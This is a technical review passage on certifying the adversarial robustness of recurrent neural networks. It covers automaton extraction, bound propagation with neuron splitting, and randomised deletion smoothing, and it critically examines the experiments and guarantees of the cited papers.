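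This can work well, for example, on the network for grammar 4 that wrongly rejects every string with exactly one 0. Suppose we check it around the string of 14 1s, at radius 1. L* starts by running the network on the empty string, 0, 1, 00 and 01. The network rejects only 0 and 01, so L* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every string with an odd number of 0s. This automaton doesn't match the network on all strings, but it predicts that the network rejects all 14 neighbours, each of which contains exactly one 0. Running the network on any one of them confirms an adversarial sample, after six runs in total. A test on 1,000 random strings could easily miss the fault.

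The definition has no oracle, so it treats every rejected neighbour of an accepted string as an adversarial sample. Under grammar 4, it would count the correct rejection of 1000 as a failure at 1001. An analyst can fix this by restricting the neighbourhood to strings the grammar accepts, and the restricted neighbourhood is still regular.

### The robustness runs

Khmelnitsky and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing languages and distances for which a permitted change never alters the correct label. One language contains all even-length strings over two symbols, and is paired with Hamming distance. Another contains strings of a's and b's between two c's, and for this one they permitted only substitutions that keep this form. The last two come from a communication protocol and an online shop. For these, they added a dummy symbol that has no effect and defined distance as the number of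 dummies inserted.

They trained an LSTM on each language and selected 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings of length 50 to 500. For each string, they checked every radius from 1 to 5 with $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.01$. They compared the property-directed method with two ways of sampling from the neighbourhood. On the first two languages, the property-directed method averaged 15.7 seconds, and the sampling methods averaged 24.0 and 32.5 seconds.

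Every network had reached 100% accuracy, and all three methods declared every network robust. The runs therefore compare only speed. No network was known to have adversarial samples, so the runs don't measure how often each method would have missed one.

Even the speed comparison is doubtful. The paper describes the smaller sample size of 530 strings only for the property-directed method and for extraction first, which suggests that the sampling methods drew 26,492 strings per check. If their running time is proportional to the number of strings, using 530 would cut the 24.0 seconds to about half a second.

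### What the probability refers to

The three methods also didn't draw their strings from the same source.

| Method | Strings drawn in the robustness runs |
|---|---|
| Sampling by modification | random changes to the given string, within the radius |
| Sampling from the neighbourhood automaton | strings of a given length in the neighbourhood, all equally likely |
| Property-directed verification | not stated; the definition and the theorem use random strings of every length |

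In the definition, a random string stops with probability $p$ before each new symbol, so it has exactly $n$ symbols with probability $p(1-p)^n$. For $n = 50$, this is at most 0.0073 for any $p$, and the maximum is smaller for longer strings. A Hamming neighbourhood contains only strings of one length, so the neighbourhood of a string with 50 or more symbols has total probability below 0.01. Every network that accepts the string is therefore 0.01-adversarially robust at every radius, even if it rejects every other string.

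At radius 5, the neighbourhood of a 50-symbol binary string contains about two in a billion of the strings of that length. When the length is also random, a draw lands in the neighbourhood with probability at most $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$, and the chance that any of 530 draws does is less than one in a hundred million. Neighbourhoods made by inserting dummies include strings of several lengths, but their alphabets have five and eight symbols, so a draw is even less likely to land in one.

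If the property-directed method drew its strings this way, its random test contributed nothing to the robustness verdicts, and any adversarial sample must have come from the learned automaton. The reported times fit this reading. On the protocol and the online shop, the property-directed method took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of the length of the string, while both sampling methods took longer as the string grew. If the property-directed method had drawn its strings from the neighbourhood, they would have become longer too, and its time would probably have increased.

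An automaton can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a network has learned to accept binary strings of even length, but wrongly rejects those that contain twenty 1s in a row. The network accepts the string of nineteen 1s followed by thirty-one 0s, but flipping the twentieth digit gives an adversarial sample at distance 1.

L* runs the network on the empty string, 0, 1, 00 and 01, gets the correct answer each time, and proposes the correct two-state automaton. This automaton rejects no string of length 50, so the neighbourhood check passes. In the random test that follows, $p = 0.02$ gives strings an average length of 49, and each string contains twenty 1s in a row with probability at most 0.003%. A sample of 530 strings therefore has at least a 98% chance of missing the fault, in which case the method would declare the network robust at this string. Sampling from the radius-1 neighbourhood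 would almost certainly find the fault, since one of its 51 strings is the adversarial sample.

### Sampling within the neighbourhood

If $\varepsilon$ refers to the neighbourhood itself, with every string in it equally likely, the guarantee does concern the string in question. But it can still allow many errors: for a binary string of length 100 and a neighbourhood of radius 5, 1% of the neighbourhood is about 794,000 adversarial samples.

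Those errors could also be the ones that matter most. About 95% of the strings within radius 5 are at distance exactly 5, and only 0.2% are within distance 3. A network could misclassify every string within three substitutions of the original and still meet the definition at radius 5. A test on 530 strings would miss these errors about a third of the time. Checking each radius separately, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues did, makes it much harder for such a network to pass. Another remedy is to pick a distance from 1 to 5 with equal probability, then pick a random string at that distance. Sampling by modification may have worked like this, but the paper doesn't give the number of changes per string.

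The property-directed method can also draw its strings in other ways. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the 138 specifications with three kinds of random test, on a slower computer and with a limit of five minutes:

| Source of the test strings | Average time | Specifications with an error found |
|---|---|---|
| random strings of every length | 89 s | 94 |
| strings that the proposed automaton accepts or rejects | 37.6 s | 109 |
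| search for strings on which the network is close to undecided | 176.6 s | 30 |

Using the proposed automaton to generate strings found the most errors in the least time, but it changes what the certificate means. The guarantee then refers to a distribution that depends on the automaton, which isn't known until the method has finished. The researchers also adjusted the sampling to avoid drawing the same string twice, so the draws are no longer independent, although both formulas require independence. The search for undecided strings isn't random sampling, so it gives no statistical guarantee.

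For small neighbourhoods, running the network on every string can take less work than sampling, and it gives a sound certificate rather than a statistical one. There are 20,876 binary strings within three substitutions of a string of length 50, fewer than the 26,492 draws that the Hoeffding formula requires. With the formula that requires fewer draws, sampling saves work from radius 2 onwards. At radius 2 it takes 530 draws instead of 1,276 runs of the network, but a network with 12 adversarial samples in that neighbourhood would still meet the definition.

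## Automata for networks with numerical inputs

A string over a finite alphabet has finitely many neighbours at each distance, so an analyst can list or sample them. Audio recordings and sensor data are sequences of numbers, and each number has infinitely many others close to it. A standard automaton has a finite alphabet, so extracting one from a network with numerical inputs requires first grouping the numbers into blocks, as Ma and colleagues did with car positions.

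Sorting numbers into blocks loses the information that matters for robustness. Suppose a network reads temperatures and each block is one degree wide. The readings 3.0 and 3.9 become the same symbol, so the automaton can't distinguish them, even if the network changes its answer at 3.5. The readings 3.99 and 4.01 become different symbols at edit distance 1, the same distance as between 3.99 and 40. With narrower blocks, the network can still change its answer inside a block, and the alphabet becomes unmanageable. If each audio frame consists of 40 numbers, even ten blocks per number give $10^{40}$ symbols.

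Text is an easier case. A network reads each word as a vector of numbers, its embedding, but editing a text can only produce the vectors of actual words, so an automaton can use words as its symbols. The automaton still has no information about which words are similar, so replacing "good" with "great" counts as just as large a change as replacing it with "awful".

### Cells in the space of hidden states

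In *DeepStellar* (2019), Du, Xie and colleagues leave the inputs out of the model and divide up the hidden states instead. They run the network on its training data, record every hidden vector, and use principal component analysis to find the $k$ directions in which these vectors vary most. Splitting each direction into $m$ equal intervals gives $m^k$ cells, or 1,000 for $k = 3$ and $m = 10$. They then count how often the network moves from each cell to each other cell, which produces a Markov chain, a model that gives only the probability of each next cell.

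The similarity of two inputs is the number of cells that both visit divided by the number that at least one visits. It was 0.71 for recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature".

This similarity can help detect adversarial samples. If the network misclassifies a perturbed picture of a 3 as an 8, the picture's path through the cells should differ from the paths of real 8s. In a companion paper, *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, Du, Xie and colleagues report results for Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech, which has 122 million parameters, and for an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits. The best detection scores were 89% for speech and 97% for digits.

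They call these scores accuracies, but their table reports the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial sample as more suspicious than a random genuine input, so guessing scores 50%. The grid with 80 intervals in each of three directions scored 97% on digits but exactly 50% on speech. The researchers also fitted the detector to samples from known attacks, so the scores don't show how well it would detect an attack designed to evade it.

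DeepStellar can also guide a search for adversarial samples. The search makes small changes to test images and keeps the changed images that reach new cells or transitions. The table gives the results for an LSTM and a GRU trained on digits. DeepTest, an earlier tool, treats the network as feed-forward.

| Search | Adversarial samples, LSTM | Transitions covered, LSTM | Adversarial samples, GRU | Transitions covered, GRU |
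|---|---|---|---|---|
| guided by new cells | 87,596 | 53% | 69,777 | 43% |
| guided by new transitions | 41,614 | 96% | 35,228 | 94% |
| random | 2,219 | 74% | 19,738 | 72% |
| DeepTest | 300 | 26% | 244 | 21% |

The search that covered the most transitions found about half as many adversarial samples as the search guided by cells, so high coverage is poor evidence that few errors remain.

The Markov chain doesn't record which input causes a transition or what the network outputs, so it can't be used to determine how the network would classify a perturbed input or to certify robustness. Du and colleagues leave labelling transitions with inputs and verifying properties to future work.

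### A robustness score for each word

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds the inputs. It defines robustness at one position of a sequence as the probability that the network's output $k$ steps later stays the same when the element at that position is replaced at random. If "that" can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability, and only "the" changes the output, the robustness is 2/3.

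Measuring this for every new input would take many runs of the network, so Marble does most of the computation in advance. It groups hidden states into cells and words into sets of synonyms, and stores an average score for each combination. If the scores in a cell differ too much, k-means sorts them into two groups and a support vector machine splits the cell accordingly. The resulting model is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose probabilities depend on the input.

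In Du and colleagues' example, a cell contains three hidden states, at which a random replacement gives output 1 with probability 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The stored average is 5/9, so a sentence that reaches the third state gets that score for output 1, although the true probability is 1/3. The average squared error, 4/81, exceeds the example's tolerance of 1/27, so the cell splits.

The experiments used tolerances of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The algorithm as printed could never split a cell at a tolerance of 1.0, because the average squared distance of probability distributions from their mean is always below 1. But the models built with this tolerance have hundreds or thousands of cells, so the program must have applied the tolerance differently.

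Du and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on each of three data sets. To test the scores, they replaced one word in a text with a random synonym and checked whether the prediction changed. The table compares the results of replacing the word that Marble scored lowest, a random word and the word it scored highest. The last column gives the average share of steps in new texts for which the LSTM's model had no entry.

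| Texts | Changed, lowest score | Changed, random word | Changed, highest score | Steps without an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| news titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 39.9% |
| online comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| film reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 21.3% |

The scores are useful for ranking words, but they do not certify robustness. Even the highest-scoring word had synonyms that changed the prediction. A score averages over several hidden states and relies on a sample of replacements, so it can be high even when one synonym changes the prediction. The experiments also used $k = 0$, so the scores reflect only the output immediately after the changed word, not the final prediction at the end of the text.

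Du and colleagues compare Marble with POPQORN, which bounds the network's output directly. Marble took 0.03 seconds per news title, while POPQORN took 52.8 minutes and finished only 42 titles. But POPQORN proves that no embedding within a certain distance changes the answer, while Marble estimates how often synonyms change it. Du and colleagues distinguish verification, which gives guarantees, from quantification, which gives scores.

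When only one word is replaced with a synonym, running the network on every changed text may take so little compute that neither tool is needed. If each word of a nine-word title has ten synonyms, there are only 90 changed titles.

### Boxes on the transitions

In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle use an automaton that reads numerical inputs directly. They label each transition with a box, which has one interval for each coordinate of the input. The automaton can follow a transition if the input lies in its box. To keep the number of transitions finite, the analyst divides the input space into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers, and each box must lie within a single class.

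The method builds an interval lattice automaton in three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of sequences and record a trace for each, consisting of the input, hidden vector and output at every step.
2. Combine the traces into a tree. Inputs of the same class follow the same branch, and the box on that branch grows until it contains them all. Each state also has a box around its hidden vectors. If two traces follow the same branches but have different outputs, the classes are too coarse, and the analyst has to try finer ones.
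3. Merge similar states by Merrill and Tsilivis's rule, comparing the centres of the hidden-vector boxes. Merging also joins the boxes of transitions that now connect the same states and belong to the same class.

If one trace starts with 1.4 and another with 3.4, the first transition covers the interval from 1.4 to 3.4. The automaton then treats 2.0 like 1.4 and 3.4, although no trace contains it.

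The researchers tested the method on Elman networks for the seven Tomita grammars and for versions of them that take real numbers as input. In these versions, numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The numerical version of grammar 1 accepts sequences of numbers from 0 to 10, and the version of grammar 4 rejects sequences with three negative numbers in a row.

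Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle replaced the workshop version's results after finding errors in their code for merging and minimisation and in the training of the networks. In the corrected results, the automata agreed with their networks on every test sequence for all 14 languages. The automata for grammars 1 to 7 have 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states, whether the inputs are numbers or symbols. These are the smallest possible sizes if a missing transition counts as rejection.

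The perfect fidelity score for the original grammar 6 is puzzling. The network was 99.89% accurate, so a correct three-state automaton should disagree with it on about one string in a thousand. The researchers may have used different test strings to measure accuracy and fidelity, or rounded the fidelity.

The tests with real numbers are also easier than they may seem, because only the sign of each number matters. The automata's sizes suggest that the researchers divided the inputs into negative and non-negative numbers. If so, they had already given the method the correct two-symbol alphabet. People working with real sensor data may not know where the important boundaries lie. The tests also didn't involve perturbing any inputs.

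### Covering the traces but not the network

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle describe their automaton as an over-approximation of the recorded traces, meaning it accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. An over-approximation of the network itself would be far more useful, because it would accept everything the network accepts. If it rejected all the neighbours of a rejected sequence, the network would also reject them.

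The automaton doesn't support that argument. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle warn that, with too few traces, it may reject sequences that the network accepts. Suppose that the network for the real-valued grammar 1 correctly rejects −0.3 but wrongly accepts −0.03, and that no trace contains a number between −0.1 and 0. The automaton rejects both, so it doesn't reveal the adversarial sample.

Around an accepted sequence, we have to prove that the network accepts every neighbour with the same correct label. An automaton that accepts too much can't prove this. For example, a network might accept numbers from 0 to 10 except those between 4.99 and 5.01. If the traces contain numbers from 0.2 to 9.7 but none in the gap, the automaton gets a single interval from 0.2 to 9.7. It accepts 5.00, which the network rejects, so it misses the adversarial sample next to 4.98. It also rejects 9.8, which the network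 accepts.

If a trace contained a number in the gap, the different outputs would show that the classes were too coarse. But 300 random numbers between 0 and 10 all miss a gap of this width about 55% of the time. To rule out such gaps, we would have to bound the network's update over every point in the box, as in the proof by regions.

DeepStellar's model has the same limitation, since Du and colleagues also describe it as an over-approximation of observed traces.

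### Automata that remember numbers

Boxes restrict each number separately, so they can't express a rule such as "every number is larger than the one before". *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses automata with registers, which store numbers from the input for later comparison. An automaton with one register can recognise increasing sequences by storing the latest number and comparing the next one with it.

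Hong and colleagues also give an exact algorithm for computing the robustness of such an automaton, which searches for the smallest change to the input that flips the output. Infinitely many changes are possible, but they prove that checking a finite set of values is enough. This set contains the numbers in the given sequence, the constants in the automaton and a few limits, with tiny offsets where a rule uses "less than" instead of "at most". For the increasing sequence 1, 4, 6, the smallest change to the last number that flips the output is lowering it to 4, a change of 2. The problem then becomes a shortest-path search, which takes polynomial time for a fixed number of registers.

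The algorithm verifies an automaton rather than the recurrent network itself. Hong and colleagues tested their method on LSTMs and transformers, using these networks only to label sequences. A local search finds an automaton that fits the labels, and the method then compares it with the network on 600 random sequences, allowing up to 30 disagreements. On sequences where the two agree, the algorithm looks for a small change that reverses the automaton's answer, and if it finds one, it runs the network on the changed sequence. Hong and colleagues state that the final guarantee concerns the automaton, and that the network may still change its answer nearby where the automaton does not.

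The experiments covered 19 tasks, with two networks per task and five measures of distance, for a total of 190 runs. In 142 runs, the method found a small change to the input that reversed both the automaton's answer and the network's. In 38, it accepted an automaton and reported the result as "robust", and the other ten were inconclusive. In the 180 runs that reached a verdict, the method also discarded 1,837 changes that reversed the automaton's answer but not the network's, which shows how often the two differed close to a decision boundary.

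The 142 changes are real, but they are not necessarily adversarial samples, because the method doesn't check whether the correct label has changed too. Under dynamic time warping, a distance for sequences that run at different speeds, repeating a number adds no distance. The sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 are therefore at distance 0, but only the first is strictly increasing, so a correct network must classify them differently. All 38 runs with this distance returned "non-robust".

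### Exact translation of feed-forward networks

An automaton can exactly represent a network with numerical inputs if it reads each number digit by digit. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) does this for feed-forward networks. Since a real number can have infinitely many digits, the paper uses Büchi automata, which have finitely many states but read infinite strings. A Büchi automaton accepts a string if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.

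Such automata can handle arithmetic on real numbers. To add two numbers, for instance, an automaton only has to track the carry as it reads their digits side by side. Bollig uses Büchi automata to decide statements of linear real arithmetic, which can describe networks with ReLU activations. To check robustness, an analyst can combine the network's automaton with one that accepts input-output pairs where the input is close to a given point and the output is wrong. If the combined automaton accepts nothing, there is no adversarial sample near that point.

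That last check takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, but *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* describes the network's automaton as exponential in size. The paper's prototype uses automata on finite strings, which are more efficient but less precise.

For sequences of one fixed length, an analyst could unroll a recurrent ReLU network into a feed-forward network and translate that into an automaton. The unrolled network grows with the length of the sequence, so the automaton could become enormous even for short sequences. No algorithm can translate every recurrent ReLU network into a Büchi automaton that covers sequences of all lengths. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether a network accepts any input by checking whether its automaton does, and that problem is undecidable for these networks.

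## Certifying the network directly, without an automaton

An automaton built from recorded runs can miss a fault on inputs that weren't recorded. Bound propagation avoids this by working with ranges instead of individual inputs. It starts from all the inputs within a given distance of the original and calculates limits on the hidden values and output scores they can produce. If the network's answer can't change within those limits, the network is certified as robust for all those inputs.

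The analyst fixes the number of steps, $m$, and writes out the update $m$ times, which turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward one that receives a new input at each layer. This unrolling avoids the undecidable questions about strings of every length, but each certificate covers sequences of only one length.

### Straight lines around a curved function

Suppose the input is a sequence of vectors, and each vector can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The network computes a score $F_i$ for each class $i$ and chooses the class with the highest score. If it chooses class $j$ for the original sequence, the aim is to prove that $F_j$ stays above every other score for all perturbed sequences.

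The network's matrices cause no difficulty, because it is easy to find the largest and smallest values of a linear function over a range. The activation functions are harder. ReLU, for example, bends at zero. If the value $v$ that enters a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, two parallel lines enclose the function:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

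If the range doesn't cross zero, ReLU is a straight line there, so the bounds are exact. Functions such as tanh are curved, so straight-line bounds always leave some gap.

The verifier then bounds each class's score as follows:

1. Work forwards through the steps and find a range for every value that enters an activation function.
2. Start from the score, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden values. For an upper bound, replace each activation with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
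3. This gives a linear function of the previous hidden state and the last input. Repeat the replacement at each earlier step until only inputs remain.
4. Find the maximum of this linear function over the permitted inputs.

Swapping the lines and finding the minimum gives a lower bound. In step 4, if each input $x$ has coefficients $w$ and can move from its original value $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, its largest contribution is $w\cdot x_0 + \varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

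With $\gamma_i^L$ and $\gamma_i^U$ for the lower and upper bounds on class $i$'s score, the network is robust if

$$\gamma_j^L > \gamma_i^U \quad\text{for every other class } i.$$

A network with one hidden unit shows how direct certification works and how it can fail. The network starts from $h_0 = 0$ and updates the hidden value by $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - h_{t-1})$ for two steps. The score for "reject" is $h_2$, and the score for "accept" is always 0.85. On the input (0.1, 0.6), the hidden values are 0.1 and 0.5, so the network accepts because 0.5 is less than 0.85.

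Let each number move by up to 0.2. At step 1, the value entering the ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so $h_1$ lies between $0.75x_1$ and $0.75x_1 + 0.075$. At step 2, the value is always positive, so $h_2 = x_2 - h_1$ exactly. Since $h_1$ has a negative weight here, the upper bound uses its lower line:

$$h_2 \le x_2 - 0.75x_1 \le 0.8 + 0.075 = 0.875.$$

This is more than 0.85, so the test fails. Yet the network is robust, because $h_1$ can't be negative and so $h_2$ never exceeds 0.8. The method is sound, since it never certifies an input that isn't robust, but incomplete, since it leaves some robust inputs uncertified.

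### Searching for the largest certified radius

The verifier finds the largest perturbation it can certify by repeating the test with different values of $\varepsilon$. In the example, a binary search succeeds at 0.1, fails at 0.2, succeeds at 0.15 and 0.175, fails at 0.1875, and settles at about 0.185. This largest certified radius is a lower bound on the maximal tolerable perturbation. The network's answer can't change until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.25, so the bound is about three-quarters of the true value.

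Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) introduced this search for recurrent networks in *POPQORN*, and describe their verifier as the first to give such guarantees for them. It covers Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They tested it on 12 Elman networks and LSTMs that classify handwritten digits. They compared the certified radius with the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack found, which is an upper bound on the tolerance, and with CLEVER, a score that estimates the tolerance from the network's gradients. CLEVER came close to the attack's result but gives no guarantee. The certified radius generally shrank as the number of steps grew.

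The test never uses the correct label. If the network classifies the original input correctly, a certificate rules out adversarial samples within the radius. Otherwise, it only proves that the network stays wrong within that radius. Lin and Hong certify the network's answer without checking whether it is correct, so some of their certificates may be for misclassified inputs.

Comparing separate bounds on each class's score also loses information. Suppose the correct class always scores 0.1 higher than another class, but both scores rise and fall together by 0.3. The correct class's lowest score is then below the other's highest, so the test fails even with exact bounds, although the correct class always scores higher. Bounding the difference between the two scores would avoid this.

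### Planes for LSTMs

An LSTM is harder to bound than an Elman network because it multiplies uncertain values. Its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much information the network keeps, adds and outputs. Each hidden value, for instance, is the product of a gate and the tanh of a cell value. This product depends on two variables, so its graph is a curved surface, and the verifier has to bound it with planes instead of lines.

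Ko and colleagues find these planes by gradient descent. On 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with 14. That is about four minutes of GPU time per input for the shorter LSTMs and 23 minutes for the longer ones.

Later verifiers mostly tried to fit the planes more tightly. According to Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Cert-RNN (2021) uses tangents to bound sigmoid and tanh more precisely, treats the products case by case, and gets better results than POPQORN. Prover (2021) chooses each plane to minimise its average distance from the surface at sampled points. The plane can still cut through the surface between those points, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

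Lin and colleagues call their verifier DeepPrism. The two planes and the four sides of the permitted range enclose a box with a sloping top and bottom, which they call a truncated rectangular prism. DeepPrism looks for planes that give this prism a small volume and surface area. The volume is the area of the base times the distance between the planes at the centre.

They tested it on LSTMs that read each image of a handwritten digit in four or seven pieces. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that each verifier certified at $\varepsilon = 0.012$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this $\varepsilon$ is about three steps on the usual 0 to 255 grey scale.

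| Steps | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took about two to six seconds per image in these tests. Its advantage over Prover was much smaller for speech, at most three recordings in 100. For film reviews, it certified 84 at the smallest perturbation, compared with Prover's 77, but only two at the largest. The comparison with RNN-Guard on film reviews is doubtful because RNN-Guard's scores of 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0 are the same as those listed for spoken digits.

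Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to choosing the two planes together, whereas Prover chooses them separately. But in their formulas, no constraint or term contains coefficients from both planes, so solving for each plane separately would give the same result. The volume measures the same thing as Prover's average distance, apart from the sampling. Only the surface area is new, and it favours flatter planes.

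DeepPrism can also divide the range into parts, find planes for each part and combine them with weights chosen by gradient descent. For a two-layer LSTM at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it certified 18 images with two triangular parts and 64 with 16 rectangles. The combined plane is a valid bound only if each plane holds over the whole range, not just its own part, and Lin and colleagues don't state that they require this. Some columns of running times are identical in the tables for different networks, so it is uncertain how much time the finer divisions take.

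### Splitting a neuron in two

Lin and Hong start from POPQORN's bounds and refine them only where a certificate fails. They illustrate this with made-up figures for a two-step network at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The correct class has a lower bound of 0.18, but the strongest competing class has an upper bound of 0.21, so the certificate fails.

Two neurons have ranges that cross zero. The one at step 1 ranges from −0.04 to 0.09, and the one at step 2 from −0.02 to 0.05. For a ReLU, the formula above puts the lines about 0.028 apart for the first neuron and 0.014 apart for the second. The error at step 1 also passes through the next update before it reaches the output, so splitting starts with that neuron. One branch assumes that its value is at least 0, and the other that it is at most 0. ReLU is a straight line in each branch, so this neuron no longer adds any error.

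| Branch | Lower bound, correct class | Upper bound, strongest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| before splitting | 0.18 | 0.21 | fails |
| value at least 0 | 0.23 | 0.19 | certified |
| value at most 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 | certified |

Every input belongs to at least one branch, so together the two proofs certify the original range. The neuron at step 2 needs no split.

The same step also works on the one-unit network from the earlier example. If $x_1$ is at most 0, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 0.8. If $x_1$ is at least 0, then $h_2 = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 0.8. In both cases $h_2$ is below 0.85, so the split certifies the input at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

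That argument relies on $x_1$ not being negative in the second case. Lin and Hong's formulas use the branch's assumption to draw the lines, but take the final maximum over the whole original range, including inputs that belong only to the other branch. On the one-unit network, this would give $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$, and the certificate would fail. The result is still sound, but if their program follows the formulas, it misses certificates that the same splits could provide.

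Splitting $k$ neurons can produce $2^k$ branches, so it is important to choose the right neurons. Lin and Hong rank neurons by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each hidden value contributes to the output. They split the five highest-ranked neurons whose ranges cross zero, starting with the earliest time step, because an early split tightens the bounds at all later steps. For LSTMs, they look for the split point, not necessarily zero, that leaves the least area between the bounding lines and the function.

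In their tests, they increased $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. When the basic method first failed on an input, they tried splitting at the same $\varepsilon$. The table shows how often splitting succeeded for networks with 32 hidden units, each tested on 50 inputs. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and the pen strokes trace handwritten digits.

| Data and network | Fewest steps | Inputs recovered | Most steps | Inputs recovered |
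|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 8 | 33 of 47 | 32 | 17 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 8 | 28 of 50 | 32 | 10 of 50 |
| pen strokes, ReLU | 30 | 24 of 50 | 45 | 11 of 50 |
| pen strokes, tanh | 30 | 19 of 50 | 45 | 9 of 50 |
| digits, LSTM | 1 | 14 of 16 | 7 | 8 of 50 |

The first row starts from 47 inputs because the basic method certified the other three at every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1.

A recovery may be a small improvement. It means that splitting certified the first $\varepsilon$ at which the basic method failed. That value is only 0.001 above the last one the basic method certified, unless the basic method had already failed at 0.005. The tests don't measure how much further splitting could have extended the radius. The one-step LSTM is also barely recurrent, because it never uses a hidden state from an earlier input.

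### Errors that grow with every step

Splitting recovered fewer inputs when the sequences were longer, because the number of splits was limited while the number of approximations grew. Every step adds gaps between the lines and the activation functions, which the recurrent weights carry forward and can enlarge. With 128 hidden units and tanh, splitting recovered none of the 50 pen-stroke inputs at 35 or 40 steps.

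*STR-Cert* (2024) describes the same problem in networks that read text in images. LSTM-based models produce letters one at a time, so longer words add steps at which precision is lost. A transformer that predicts all letters in parallel doesn't get deeper for longer words. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the share of certified images fell more steeply for the LSTM-based models than for the transformer.

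This also makes it harder to use certificates to find a network's weak points. Ko and colleagues perturbed one input at a time and looked for the steps with the smallest certified radius. A small radius may mean that the network is sensitive to that input, or only that the bounds are looser, because an early input passes through more approximations than a late one.

Training can reduce the problem. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes an LSTM that compares the first and last words of a sequence and outputs 1 if they match. An attacker may replace any or all of the words in between with any word in the vocabulary, which never changes the correct label. The researchers trained the network to keep its bounds tight as well as to answer correctly. They then certified all 1,000 test sequences with a simpler method that gives each value a range without using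 lines.

In this task, a ten-word sequence from a 1,000-word vocabulary has $10^{24}$ permitted versions. One calculation covers them all, which no search through individual strings could do. However, the task is artificial, and the training sequences were only three to ten words long.

### From small numerical changes to edits

Most of these certificates cover small changes to numbers, and they don't transfer easily to strings of 0s and 1s. Flipping a digit changes its vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a Euclidean distance of about 1.41. If every vector can move that far, the certificate has to cover flips at all positions at once, and therefore every string of that length.

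An analyst could wait until the last step to limit the number of flips. The bounds on the scores are linear, so after calculating lines that hold for every string, the analyst can pick the $r$ positions where a flip worsens the bounds most. This would give a sound certificate for Hamming distance $r$. But the lines would still have to allow for flips at every position, so they might be too loose to prove anything. For small $r$, running the network on every neighbour is simpler and exact.

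Insertions and deletions are harder still, because they shift all the later symbols to different steps. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni addressed them in 2021 with ARC, a method for LSTMs. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), the user defines a set of string transformations, and ARC certifies the network over all the strings they can produce. A transformation might delete a word, for example. The guarantee therefore depends on the chosen transformations rather than on a general edit distance. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that ARC is feasible only for small sets of transformations.

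### Certificates from random deletion

Huang and colleagues certify robustness under a general edit distance by changing the classifier. The new classifier deletes each symbol of the input with probability $p$ and runs the original network on what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common result. This is a form of randomised smoothing, a method first developed for images.

A short argument shows why deletion helps. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ at $r$ positions, and we delete the same positions from both. With probability $p^r$, all the differing symbols disappear, and the network receives identical strings. The probability of any class can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. If the network chooses the winning class for $x$ with probability $\mu$, and there are two classes, that class also wins for $x'$ as long as

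$$\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12.$$

The certified radius is the largest whole number $r$ that satisfies this. Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

They tested the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that detects malicious software from the bytes of a file. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, it classified 91% of test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Each file took on the order of 1,000 runs of the network, whereas checking its neighbours one by one would take more than $10^{308}$.

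The formula also sets a ceiling on the radius. Even when $\mu = 1$, a certificate can't go beyond the largest $r$ for which $p^r \ge \frac12$. The median certified radius was at or near this ceiling at every deletion rate in the main test:

| Symbols deleted | Ceiling on the radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
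| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

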